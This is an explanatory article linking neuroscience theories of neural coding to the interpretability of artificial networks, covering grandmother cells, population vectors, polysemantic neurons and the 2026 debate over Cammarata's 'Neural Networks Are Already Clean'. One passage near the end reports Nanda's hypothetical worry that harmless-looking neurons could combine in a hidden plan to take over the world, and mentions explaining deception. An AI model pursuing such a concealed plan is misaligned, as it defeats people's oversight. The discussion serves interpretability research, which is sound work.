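# Neuroscience ideas about neural coding in the interpretation of deep networks

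## How can a group of neurons represent something?

Neural coding is the relation between things in the world and the activity of nerve cells, such as which cells fire, and how strongly, when an animal sees a face or moves an arm. Neuroscientists study it by recording from cells and comparing the recordings with what the animal was seeing or doing. They have disagreed for most of a century about how many cells it takes to represent one thing. It might take a single cell, a handful, or the joint activity of a very large population.

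Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what artificial neural networks do from their internal workings, face much the same question about language models and image classifiers. They have borrowed the vocabulary of neural coding and some of its methods. For example, sparse coding began as a theory of the visual cortex, and researchers now use it to break a language model's activity into readable parts. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) say the two fields share the challenge of understanding how mechanisms spread over many neurons give rise to complex behaviour.

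### The parts of an artificial network

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero or something close to it. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1, a bias of −1, and a function that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the neuron outputs 4. Inputs of 0 and 1 give 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, so it outputs 0. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the whole network does its task well.

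A layer is a set of such neurons side by side. For each input, the layer outputs a list of numbers called its activation vector. A layer of ten neurons outputs ten numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a ten-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a mixture of neurons in fixed proportions.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention layers move information from one token to another. The MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") work on each token separately. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, write out the arithmetic of an MLP layer, which in slightly simplified notation has two steps:

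a = σ(W₁γ(h) + b₁)

h′ = h + W₂a + b₂

Here h is the residual stream before the layer and h′ is the stream after it. The function γ rescales h, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are biases, and σ is the simple function from the previous example, which acts on each number in the list separately. When people talk about a language model's neurons, they usually mean the entries of a.

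Because σ acts on each entry separately, the individual neurons have a special status. Any other axes for the same space would not line up with this operation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore see some reason to hope that single MLP neurons will mean something, but no reason to expect this of single coordinates in the residual stream, which goes through no such step.

A feature is a property of the input that a neuron or a direction might represent, such as being in French or mentioning a politician. According to the same paper, the field has no agreed definition of "feature". Some of the disputes over single neurons are about what counts as one feature.

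### Local, sparse and dense codes

How many things a group of ten neurons can represent, if each is either on or off, depends on the code. In a local code, exactly one neuron is on at a time and each stands for one thing, so the group can represent ten things. In a sparse code, a few neurons are on at a time. If the number is always three, there are 120 possible patterns, so the group can represent 120 things. In a dense code, any pattern is allowed, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. These differences grow quickly with the number of neurons. A hundred neurons have 100 local patterns, 161,700 patterns with three neurons on, and about 10³⁰ patterns in all.

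On capacity alone, then, nobody would choose a local code. But capacity is not the only thing that one wants from a code.

These codes differ in how well they represent two things at once. With a local code, two neurons turn on, and it is clear which two things they stand for. With three neurons per thing, two things can turn on six neurons. Those six can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways, and whoever reads the code cannot know which division is right. In the dense code, overlaying two patterns produces another pattern that already stands for something else.

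The three codes also differ in what they lose when a neuron dies. The local code loses the one thing that neuron represented and keeps the other nine. In the sparse code, each neuron is active in 36 of the 120 patterns. If it dies, those 36 patterns have two active neurons instead of three, but all 120 remain distinct, so nothing is lost if whatever reads the code can still recognize the altered patterns. The dense code loses half its capacity, because pairs of patterns that differed only in the dead neuron become identical.

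Codes also differ in how easily they can be read. A linear readout is a weighted sum of activities compared with a threshold, which is roughly what a single downstream neuron can compute. Reading the local code this way is trivial. For the sparse code, it is enough to add up the activities of the right three neurons and check that the sum exceeds 2.5, since any other triple shares at most two neurons with the target. A linear readout can also pick out any single pattern of the dense code, but it can't pick out every possible group of patterns. For example, no weighted sum separates the patterns with an even number of active neurons from those with an odd number. A dense code may therefore contain information that a downstream neuron can't easily extract.

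### The grandmother cell

In neuroscience the argument over local codes has mostly been about perception. In 1940 Charles Sherrington considered whether the senses might converge on a single "pontifical" cell, and rejected the idea in favour of what he called a million-fold democracy. The idea came back after David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines at particular angles, and proposed that later stages combine these responses into more complex ones. Jerzy Konorski extended this hierarchy in 1967 and concluded that at the top there should be single units for faces, animals and familiar objects. Two years later Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT a story about a brain surgeon who removes all of the several thousand cells that represent a patient's mother, then moves on to grandmothers. The story gave rise to the term "grandmother cell" for a cell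 that represents a particular person or object.

Horace Barlow gave the position its most careful form in 1972, in what became known as the single-neuron doctrine. He held that perception corresponds to the activity of a small number of highly selective cells out of a very large population, and that we could therefore understand perception by finding out what each cell responds to. He called these "cardinal cells", in contrast to the single "pontifical cell" that Charles Sherrington had discussed. In the terms used above, this is a sparse code rather than a local one, but each active cell still means something by itself.

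For decades there was little evidence that a single neuron could represent a particular person or thing. Cells in the temporal cortex of monkeys responded to faces, but each cell responded to several of them. Stronger evidence came from *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005). The study recorded from eight patients with severe epilepsy, whose doctors had placed electrodes in the medial temporal lobe to locate the source of their seizures. This region includes the hippocampus and its neighbours, which are important for memory. The researchers showed each patient about 94 pictures, noted which ones made a cell respond, and then showed three to eight more pictures of the same people and things.

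One cell in the hippocampus responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and to none of the other 80 images, which included pictures of her with Brad Pitt. It fired nearly five times on average in the 300 milliseconds when its response was strongest, and was otherwise almost silent. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry", but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. The response to her written name is especially informative because the name has no visual feature in common with her face.

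The team recorded 993 units, about two thirds of them mixtures of several cells that the electrode could not separate. Of all the units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues warned in the paper itself against reading this as the discovery of grandmother cells, though many people did. First, 8 of the 51 units responded to more than one person or object. Second, the recording sessions were short, so the pictures covered a tiny part of what a cell might respond to. A day later, the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Third, if exactly one cell in the medial temporal lobe responded to Jennifer Aniston, a study that sampled some 47 units per session and showed about 90 pictures would almost certainly have missed it.

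In the team's data, about 13% of the units responded to at least one picture, and those units responded on average to 2.8% of the pictures, so a typical picture drove roughly 0.4% of the recorded units. The true share is probably lower, because the team chose many of the pictures for having already driven a cell. But even if it were a tenth of that, one picture would still drive about 400,000 of the roughly one billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe.

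Members of the group later stated the point in the title of a 2008 paper, *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*. In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers reviewed the single-cell studies and argued that they do not support distributed codes, and Quian Quiroga and Kreiman replied in *Measuring sparseness in the brain* (2010). The debate is hard to settle partly because a defender of grandmother cells can always say that the Aniston cell represents one thing after all, perhaps the women of *Friends*. If "one thing" is defined flexibly enough, no response pattern could refute the claim. Researchers can at least measure how many cells respond to a picture and how many pictures a cell responds to.

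### Tuning curves and the population vector

Unlike the on-off neurons in the ten-cell example, most real neurons change their firing rate smoothly as some property of a stimulus or movement changes. A graph of this relation is called the neuron's tuning curve.

The classic case comes from the motor cortex, which controls movement. In experiments that Apostolos Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner published in 1986, rhesus monkeys reached from a central button to one of eight others around it in three-dimensional space. Of 282 cells, 224 followed a simple rule:

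firing rate = b + k cos θ

where θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, b is a baseline and k is the strength of the tuning. One cell had a baseline of 17.4 impulses per second and a k of 17.3, so it fired at about 35 per second for movements in its preferred direction and hardly at all for the opposite one. The researchers saw no sharply tuned cells, that is, none that changed their firing for only one or two neighbouring directions.

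A single direction-tuned cell cannot fix the direction of a movement, because every direction at the same angle from its preferred one produces the same firing rate. Yet a monkey aims its arm quite precisely. The proposed solution was the population vector, which is the sum of one arrow for each cell. Each arrow lies along the cell's preferred direction, and its length is the difference between the cell's firing rate and its baseline. If the rate is below baseline, the arrow is reversed. The sum should point where the arm is going.

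Four neurons on a flat surface are enough to see it work. Let their preferred directions be 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and let each respond with 10 + 10 cos θ. For a movement at 30 degrees:

| Preferred direction | Response |
|---|---|
| 0° | 18.7 |
| 90° | 15.0 |
| 180° | 1.3 |
| 270° | 5.0 |

The responses of the neurons that prefer 0 and 180 degrees give a horizontal component of 18.66 − 1.34 = 17.32. Those of the neurons that prefer 90 and 270 degrees give a vertical component of 15 − 5 = 10. An arrow with these components points to 30 degrees. The baselines don't need to be subtracted first because they cancel when the preferred directions are evenly spaced. None of the four neurons prefers 30 degrees, and the one that prefers 0 degrees would also respond at 18.66 to a movement at 330 degrees. Together, the four neurons can represent any direction, whereas a local code with four cells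 could represent only four.

The code also degrades gradually as neurons are lost. Without the neuron at 270 degrees, the sum of the remaining responses points to about 41 degrees, an error of 11 degrees. In a population of hundreds, losing one cell would hardly change the result.

In the monkeys, the direction of movement generally fell within the 95% confidence cone around the population vector. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets*, extended the method to 475 cells. In simpler, two-dimensional tasks, the group also computed the vector every 20 milliseconds and found that it pointed in the direction of the coming movement before the arm began to move.

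The experimenters added up the arrows. Their weighted sum recovers the direction, which shows that the neurons' responses contain this information and that a linear readout can extract it (in the example, the horizontal component is the first response minus the third). It does not show that the monkey's brain performs that sum. Similarly, whenever someone trains a classifier on a language model's activations, successful decoding shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

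A population code does not require every cell to contribute equally. Panzeri, Macke and colleagues (2015) explain in their review *Neural population coding* that neurons with separate tuning curves widen the range of stimuli a population covers, while neurons with overlapping curves sharpen discrimination where the curves overlap. They also report that a small, highly informative subset of neurons can carry essentially all the information in a recorded population, which means that a population code can also be sparse.

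### Neurons that respond to several things

A polysemantic neuron is an artificial neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things, whereas a monosemantic one responds to a single thing. Neuroscientists say a neuron has mixed selectivity when it responds to a combination of task variables. For example, it might respond to a certain picture only when the animal has to remember it. In superposition, a layer uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has neurons.

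Polysemanticity and mixed selectivity describe the observed responses of a single neuron. Superposition is a hypothesis about how a whole layer stores its features, and it is one possible cause of polysemantic neurons. The ten-cell code shows how sharing neurons can have this effect. It represents 120 things with ten neurons, so each neuron has to respond to 36 of them.

Gurnee and colleagues match monosemantic neurons with local coding and the Aniston cells, superposition with sparse coding, and the need to consult a full layer with population coding. The match is suggestive but loose, because sparseness is about how few neurons are active at a time, while superposition is about how many features share the neurons. A code can have either without the other. The Aniston cells are also an awkward example of local coding, given what their discoverers wrote about them.

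### What changes when the network is artificial

Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded in sessions of about half an hour, with electrodes placed where the patients' treatment required them. Anyone who has the weights of an artificial network can record every unit, on any input, as many times as they like. The same input gives the same activations, apart from small numerical differences, so there is no need to average over noisy repetitions. Artificial networks also mostly avoid a problem that Panzeri and colleagues describe in brains, where some of the noise is common to many neurons and averaging cannot fully remove it.

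Researchers can also intervene on a network by setting a unit to zero and seeing what the network loses. They call this ablation, and it corresponds to a lesion in a brain, except that it is exact and reversible. They can also force the unit to a high value on an input that would never have activated it and see how the output changes. A short recording session covers only a small fraction of the possible stimuli. This is less of a problem for networks than for brains, but it remains a problem because nobody can run a model on every possible text.

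Spike timing has no counterpart in artificial neurons of the kind described here, which output a number that behaves like a firing rate. In the auditory system, the precise timing of spikes carries information that Panzeri and colleagues say the firing rates of other neurons cannot replace. Ideas about rates and populations therefore apply to artificial networks more readily than ideas about timing.

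Complete access to a network does not by itself explain how the network works, however. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and the connections between them, but He and colleagues point out that this map was not sufficient to describe how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. The weights of a language model are the same kind of map, with billions of entries.

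## Do single artificial neurons stand for single concepts?

Neuroscientists who study single cells look for the stimulus that makes a cell fire most and measure how much more strongly the cell responds to it than to other stimuli. In animals, they can also silence or destroy tissue to see what the animal can no longer do. Interpretability researchers began by doing the same to artificial neurons, one unit at a time. If each neuron stood for one concept, they could tell which concepts a network was representing from which neurons were active. Researchers have argued for years about whether artificial neurons work this way, and the debate picked up again in October 2026.

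### The single-cell method in artificial networks

Finding the preferred stimulus is easier in a network than in a patient. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had about 94 pictures and half an hour. A researcher with an image classifier can run it on a million pictures and keep the few dozen that activate a given unit most. Another method, feature visualization, needs no collection of pictures. It starts from random noise and repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels that raise the unit's output, until the image activates the unit very strongly.

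Both methods show only what activates a unit most strongly. A unit might respond strongly to curves and weakly to something unrelated, and these methods would miss the weak response. *Curve Detectors* (2020) looked for such responses in a family of units in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014, by sorting pictures from many levels of activation, including weak ones. The weak responses were to edges and angles, which are similar to curves, so the paper concluded that any second function would have to be rare. Each unit in the family responds most strongly to curves at its own orientation, and together the units cover all orientations, much like the direction-tuned cells of the motor cortex.

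To measure how selective a unit is, researchers adapted an index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class of images that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0, for a unit with the same average for every class, to 1, for a unit that is active for only one class. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for the other classes has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5.

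The index measures how strongly a unit prefers one class, not whether the unit has a single meaning. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, a unit might average 10 for cats, 10 for cars and 0 for every other class. Its average over the 999 classes other than cats is about 0.01, so its index is 0.998, close to the maximum of 1, even though it responds to two unrelated things. A unit that detects fur has a simple meaning, but if it averages 10 for half of the classes and 0 for the rest, its index is only 0.33.

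Averages also hide how the responses vary. A unit that always outputs 5 for cats, and outputs either 0 or 10 for dogs with equal frequency, has the same average for both. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) therefore compare whole distributions of activations. Their score uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. This distinguishes the cat responses from the dog responses, but someone still has to choose which concepts to compare.

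### Do selective units matter more?

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Ari Morcos, David Barrett and colleagues (2018) used ablation to test whether highly selective units matter more to a network than other units. They took networks that classified handwritten digits or photographs, set units to zero one at a time, and measured how much accuracy the network lost. A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the loss. This suggests that the units that are easiest for people to understand are no more important than the confusing ones.

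Bolei Zhou, Yiyou Sun and colleagues replied the same year, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, arguing that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. If a network recognizes 80% of the images in each of 1,000 equally common classes, and ablating one unit reduces accuracy on one class to zero, overall accuracy falls by only 0.08 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity does little to predict the loss in overall accuracy. But they also found that ablating a single unit could sharply reduce accuracy on particular classes, and that the unit's selectivity helped predict the size of those reductions.

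The two results are compatible, and I would not want to choose between them.

Both show what a trained network relies on, but not whether a network needs selective units in the first place.

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, put that to the test by changing what the network learned. They added a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

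A positive α rewards the network for having selective units, and a negative α penalizes it for having them. In one network trained on small photographs, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network.

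So networks can work without class-selective units. That doesn't rule out units with a single meaning, because the experiment controlled selectivity only for the classes in the training labels. A network without cat or dog units could still have units for fur, whiskers or curves.

### Cats, cars and Spider-Man

In *Zoom In*, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued for studying individual neurons as features and following the weights between them, which form what they called circuits. In InceptionV1, for example, they found a car detector that receives input from detectors for windows and wheels.

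The main obstacle was neurons such as unit 55 in layer 4e, which responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The team rejected the idea that these things had something in common, because feature visualization for the unit produced eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which didn't look like versions of the same thing. They suspected superposition instead.

The cat-car neuron became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. The blog Astral Codex Ten used it to introduce the idea to general readers in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. A later post there, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, sums up the view that had become common, that researchers looked for neurons that matched concepts one to one and soon learned that there were none.

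In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported units that look much like the Halle Berry cell. They studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, to an image of the word "spider" and to the comic-book character Spider-Man, both in costume and in drawings. Its response to the word parallels the Halle Berry cell's response to the actress's written name.

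In both the brain and CLIP, a neuron that seems to stand for one concept can also respond to related ones. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, CLIP's unit for Barack Obama responded weakly to Michelle Obama, and a unit for morning responded to pictures of breakfast. Goh and colleagues also noticed that the things that most strongly inhibited a unit were often loosely the opposites of the things that activated it.

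### Labelling every neuron in GPT-2 XL

We can learn little about most units from a few striking ones. Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore tried to label all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. They used GPT-4 because there were too many neurons to label by hand.

GPT-4 first read passages of text marked with a neuron's activation at each token, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. It then received only the explanation and new passages, and estimated the neuron's activation at each token. The researchers scored the explanation by the correlation between the estimated and real activations. Neuroscientists similarly judge a model of a cell by how well it predicts the cell's responses to new stimuli.

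A correlation of 0.7 means that the explanation accounts for about half of the variation in the neuron's activity (0.7² = 0.49). Only 5,203 neurons (1.7%) had an explanation that scored above 0.7, and the scoring included passages chosen because they activated the neuron strongly. On randomly chosen passages alone, the number fell to 732.

A low score can mean that a neuron has no simple meaning or that GPT-4 failed to find it. Explanations written by people also scored poorly, which made the first reading more plausible, but people might also have looked for the wrong kind of thing.

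### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Cammarata, who had worked on all of these projects at OpenAI, came to think that researchers had misread the main evidence for polysemantic neurons, and that people can understand most neurons if they look properly. He made this argument on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls informal and a working hypothesis.

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability and was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Such a company gains if people believe networks are easy to understand. But the essay isn't simply an advertisement, because Cammarata also questions the need for a tool that Goodfire uses. He argues that researchers may not need to untangle networks with tools like sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks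 that split a model's activity into more readable parts. One of the applied projects Goodfire lists, a system for detecting personal data at the Japanese online retailer Rakuten, uses SAEs.

The essay returns to the cat-car neuron. Cammarata had seen its grid of pictures hundreds of times before he asked what one thing they might all show. It then seemed obvious to him that they showed a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

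The additional examples are the best part of this argument, because someone who believed that the neuron arbitrarily combined cats and cars would have had no reason to expect it to respond to pool tables. But the examples don't show that the neuron responds only to the V shape, and the whiskers and shiny car fronts in the 2020 visualizations suggest that it responds to more. Cammarata seems to accept this. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, an aggregated news report, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

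He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. He blames flaws in the network's design as well as misreading, since weak tools made the flaws look worse. With the same training data and model size, but with design improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If this holds up, it is a serious problem for the view that a shortage of neurons made the layer hard to interpret, because the improved model was no larger. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an earlier LessWrong post, had already made the logical point that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

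Cammarata's main explanation for the neurons that still seem to have several meanings is what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one meaning and gains others, each related to something it already responds to. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last meanings look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know the step between them. Under superposition, by contrast, a network puts things together because they rarely occur at the same time, so they may not be connected by a series of related meanings.

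Some chains take work to uncover. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay at length on his blog thezvi, gives the example of a language-model neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of encoded characters in web links, and to some Bengali text. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the links and found words containing "pr". The Bengali also fitted once he translated it.

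### Why 1.7% became 90%

The most widely quoted result comes from a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open language model Qwen3-32B. In many recent language models, a neuron's output is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each sign is called a pole and can respond to a different kind of text, so the audit counts poles instead of neurons. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, that about 7% have two related functions, and that he and his colleagues do not yet understand 2–4%.

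He also went back to GPT-2 XL with current AI tools and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning.

| Model and year | What the study counted | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | An explanation predicts activations with a correlation above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
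| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job, often with small offshoots | About 90% |

Mowshowitz rightly objects that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The first and last rows differ in the model, what the study counted and the standard it applied.

Counting poles instead of whole neurons makes a high score easier to reach. If a neuron's positive pole responds to legal terms and its negative pole to recipes, it would count as two poles with one job each, although the neuron responds to two unrelated things. Counting this way is reasonable because a negative activation adds the opposite vector to the residual stream and so has the opposite effect on later layers. But the score is a percentage of poles, not neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole.

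The two GPT-2 XL figures concern the same model, and with a sample of 500, chance would usually shift the result by no more than about four points. But the figures use very different standards. For example, a neuron might respond to cooking words, strongly to "simmer" and weakly to "fry". It has one main meaning, but the explanation "cooking words" might fail the 2023 test because it doesn't predict how strong each response is. The 2026 standard can be too lenient, passing a neuron whose offshoots have little to do with its main meaning.

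The tools also changed. Part of the rise from 1.7% to 70% may come from better explanations and part from a more lenient standard, and we can't tell from the two figures alone how much each contributed. Using the 2023 procedure to score explanations from a 2026 model would separate the two effects.

### Is a chain of meanings one meaning?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but said it does not significantly change the big picture. One of his objections, IBTimes UK reports, is that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

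The same difficulty arose with the Aniston cell and the women of *Friends*. With enough imagination, people can find a link between almost any two things. Cammarata himself recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, arguing that the network processes them similarly. He may be right, but grouping meanings this way makes it hard to refute the claim that a neuron has "one job".

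One way to make the claim testable is to write down a neuron's supposed meaning and use it to predict the neuron's responses to examples nobody has looked at yet. The pool tables and the Bengali text were informal versions of this test. Another way is to mix the strongest examples of two unrelated neurons and count how often an auditor says the mixture has one main job. If auditors often said so, a figure of 90% would be weak evidence for the claim.

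The disagreement over words hardly matters for some purposes. Someone who wants to know why a neuron was active needs a complete list of what activates it, whether or not the items deserve a single name. If the items form a chain rather than an arbitrary mixture, knowing one helps to find the others.

### From readable neurons to a readable network

Reactions to the essay varied widely. Dean Ball of OpenAI suggested that it might mark one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. He was more cautious in his article, *The Beauty of Something Grown*, where he allowed that Cammarata might be wrong, or right about the result but wrong about what it means. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. *Media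 Monitor* also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because labelling a neuron is only a small part of explaining what a network does with it. The Hindustan Times reports a similar worry from Nanda, that a neuron for pointed objects, though harmless-sounding on its own, could combine with a neuron for socks as part of a plan to take over the world. Even accurate labels for the two neurons would not reveal the plan. Neuroscientists have long made the same argument for population codes.

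Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates. Each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as each solved word in a crossword limits the words that cross it. On this view, it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out only the parts that matter for something like deception. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels that idea highly speculative.

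Some evidence suggests that neurons are at least workable parts for such explanations. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs. In a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. Another task required the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented individual steps, such as the one from city to state, and intervening on them could change the model's answer. These tasks are narrow, however, and a plan spread over many steps would be much harder to trace.

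In November 2026, Cammarata's colleague Curt Tigges and coauthors published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical paper Cammarata had promised. In one experiment, they tested how many neurons matter at a time in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. For each token, they kept only the most active neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the others to zero. They left unchanged one further expert that processes every token. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%.

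In a blog post published on 28 November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the paper's sparsity figures all come from that one model. The post measures what share of their neurons 23 other open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, must keep to stay within the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, whose models are dense (they use all their neurons on every token), the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grow. It also falls with size in the other three dense families. But these shares are several times higher than the paper's 7.8%, so that figure does not apply to dense models.

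Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, because the total number of neurons grows much faster than the share falls. The post is an unreviewed first instalment, and it measures how many neurons a model needs without testing what any of them means. Its result is still relevant to Cammarata's hope that larger models will be easier to understand. Even if every neuron in a larger model had a clearer label, anyone explaining a single prediction would have to combine many more labels.

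## Why would a network mix several features in one neuron?

Even in the most favourable counts of readable neurons, some neurons respond to more than one thing. Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers have proposed different reasons why such neurons might be useful. Mixed selectivity, from neuroscience, makes a few variables easier to combine, while superposition, from interpretability research, fits many features into a small layer.

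### A task that specialized neurons cannot solve

Suppose an animal should respond when it hears a tone or sees a light, but not when both occur. This rule is "exclusive or" (XOR). Neuron a is on (1) when there is a tone and off (0) otherwise, and neuron b does the same for the light.

The two neurons contain all the information the animal needs, but no linear readout can extract the answer from them. A readout with weights w and v and threshold t must respond to the tone alone, so w must exceed t, and to the light alone, so v must exceed t. It must stay silent when neither occurs, so t can't be negative. But then w + v also exceeds t, so the readout wrongly responds when the tone and the light occur together.

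A third neuron that is on only when both of the others are on solves the problem. Its output is the product ab, and the readout is now a + b − 2ab with a threshold of 0.5:

| Tone (a) | Light (b) | Both (ab) | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, explain this geometrically. With only a and b, the four situations are the corners of a square. The two that call for a response are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the other two. The third neuron lifts one corner out of the plane, which turns the square into a tetrahedron, and a flat surface can separate the corners of a tetrahedron into any two groups. There are 16 ways to sort four situations into "respond" and "don't respond". A linear readout of a and b can produce 14 of them, and adding the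 third neuron makes the other two possible.

The mixing is only useful if it is nonlinear. A neuron that outputs 2a + b responds to both the tone and the light, but it adds nothing, because the readout could compute that sum itself. Fusi and colleagues therefore distinguish linear mixed selectivity from the nonlinear kind, in which the response to a combination cannot be predicted by adding the responses to its parts.

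The gap between specialized and mixed neurons widens quickly as tasks become more complex. Fusi and colleagues measure it by dimensionality, the number of axes needed to locate all the population's response patterns, plus one for their offset from the origin. With two variables that each take k values, neurons that each respond to only one variable can produce at most 2k − 1 dimensions (19 for ten values), while neurons that mix the variables nonlinearly can produce k² (100 for ten values). The number of classifications a linear readout can make grows exponentially with the dimensionality.

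### Mixed neurons in the prefrontal cortex

Rigotti, Miller, Fusi and four colleagues published the best-known experimental evidence in 2013. They analysed recordings of 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects in sequence and had to remember the objects and their order. After a delay, they either judged whether a new sequence matched the first or picked out the two objects in order by looking at them. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two kinds of test made 24 conditions.

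Many neurons responded to combinations of object, order and test. One responded to a particular object when it was shown first, and more strongly when the monkey expected the matching test. Another responded mainly to two of the objects when they were shown second, but only before the picking test and only after one particular first object.

To estimate dimensionality, the team trained linear classifiers to split the 24 conditions into two groups in different ways and estimated how many of the splits were possible. In the delay after the second object, the estimate reached the maximum of 24 dimensions, so a linear readout could make essentially any of the 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) splits. The estimate for a simulated population of specialized neurons with the same amount of noise stayed below 8 dimensions.

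The maximum of 24 dimensions is an extrapolation from 237 recorded neurons. These were too few to reach it, so the team added artificial neurons, which they made by taking real responses and swapping the labels of the objects. They checked that this did not create extra dimensions.

When the monkeys made mistakes on the picking test, dimensionality fell, even though a classifier could still identify both objects as accurately as on correct trials. So the monkeys' brains still had the information about the objects, but in a form that was less useful to a simple readout. When the researchers subtracted the nonlinear part of each neuron's response, the difference in dimensionality between correct and wrong trials almost disappeared.

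This link between mixing and performance doesn't prove that the loss of mixing caused the errors, because a lapse of attention could have produced both. Fusi and colleagues mention a result that is closer to an intervention, in which a moderate dose of amphetamine enhanced the separation of the high-dimensional components of prefrontal activity and higher doses reversed the effect. But amphetamine also changes much else in the brain.

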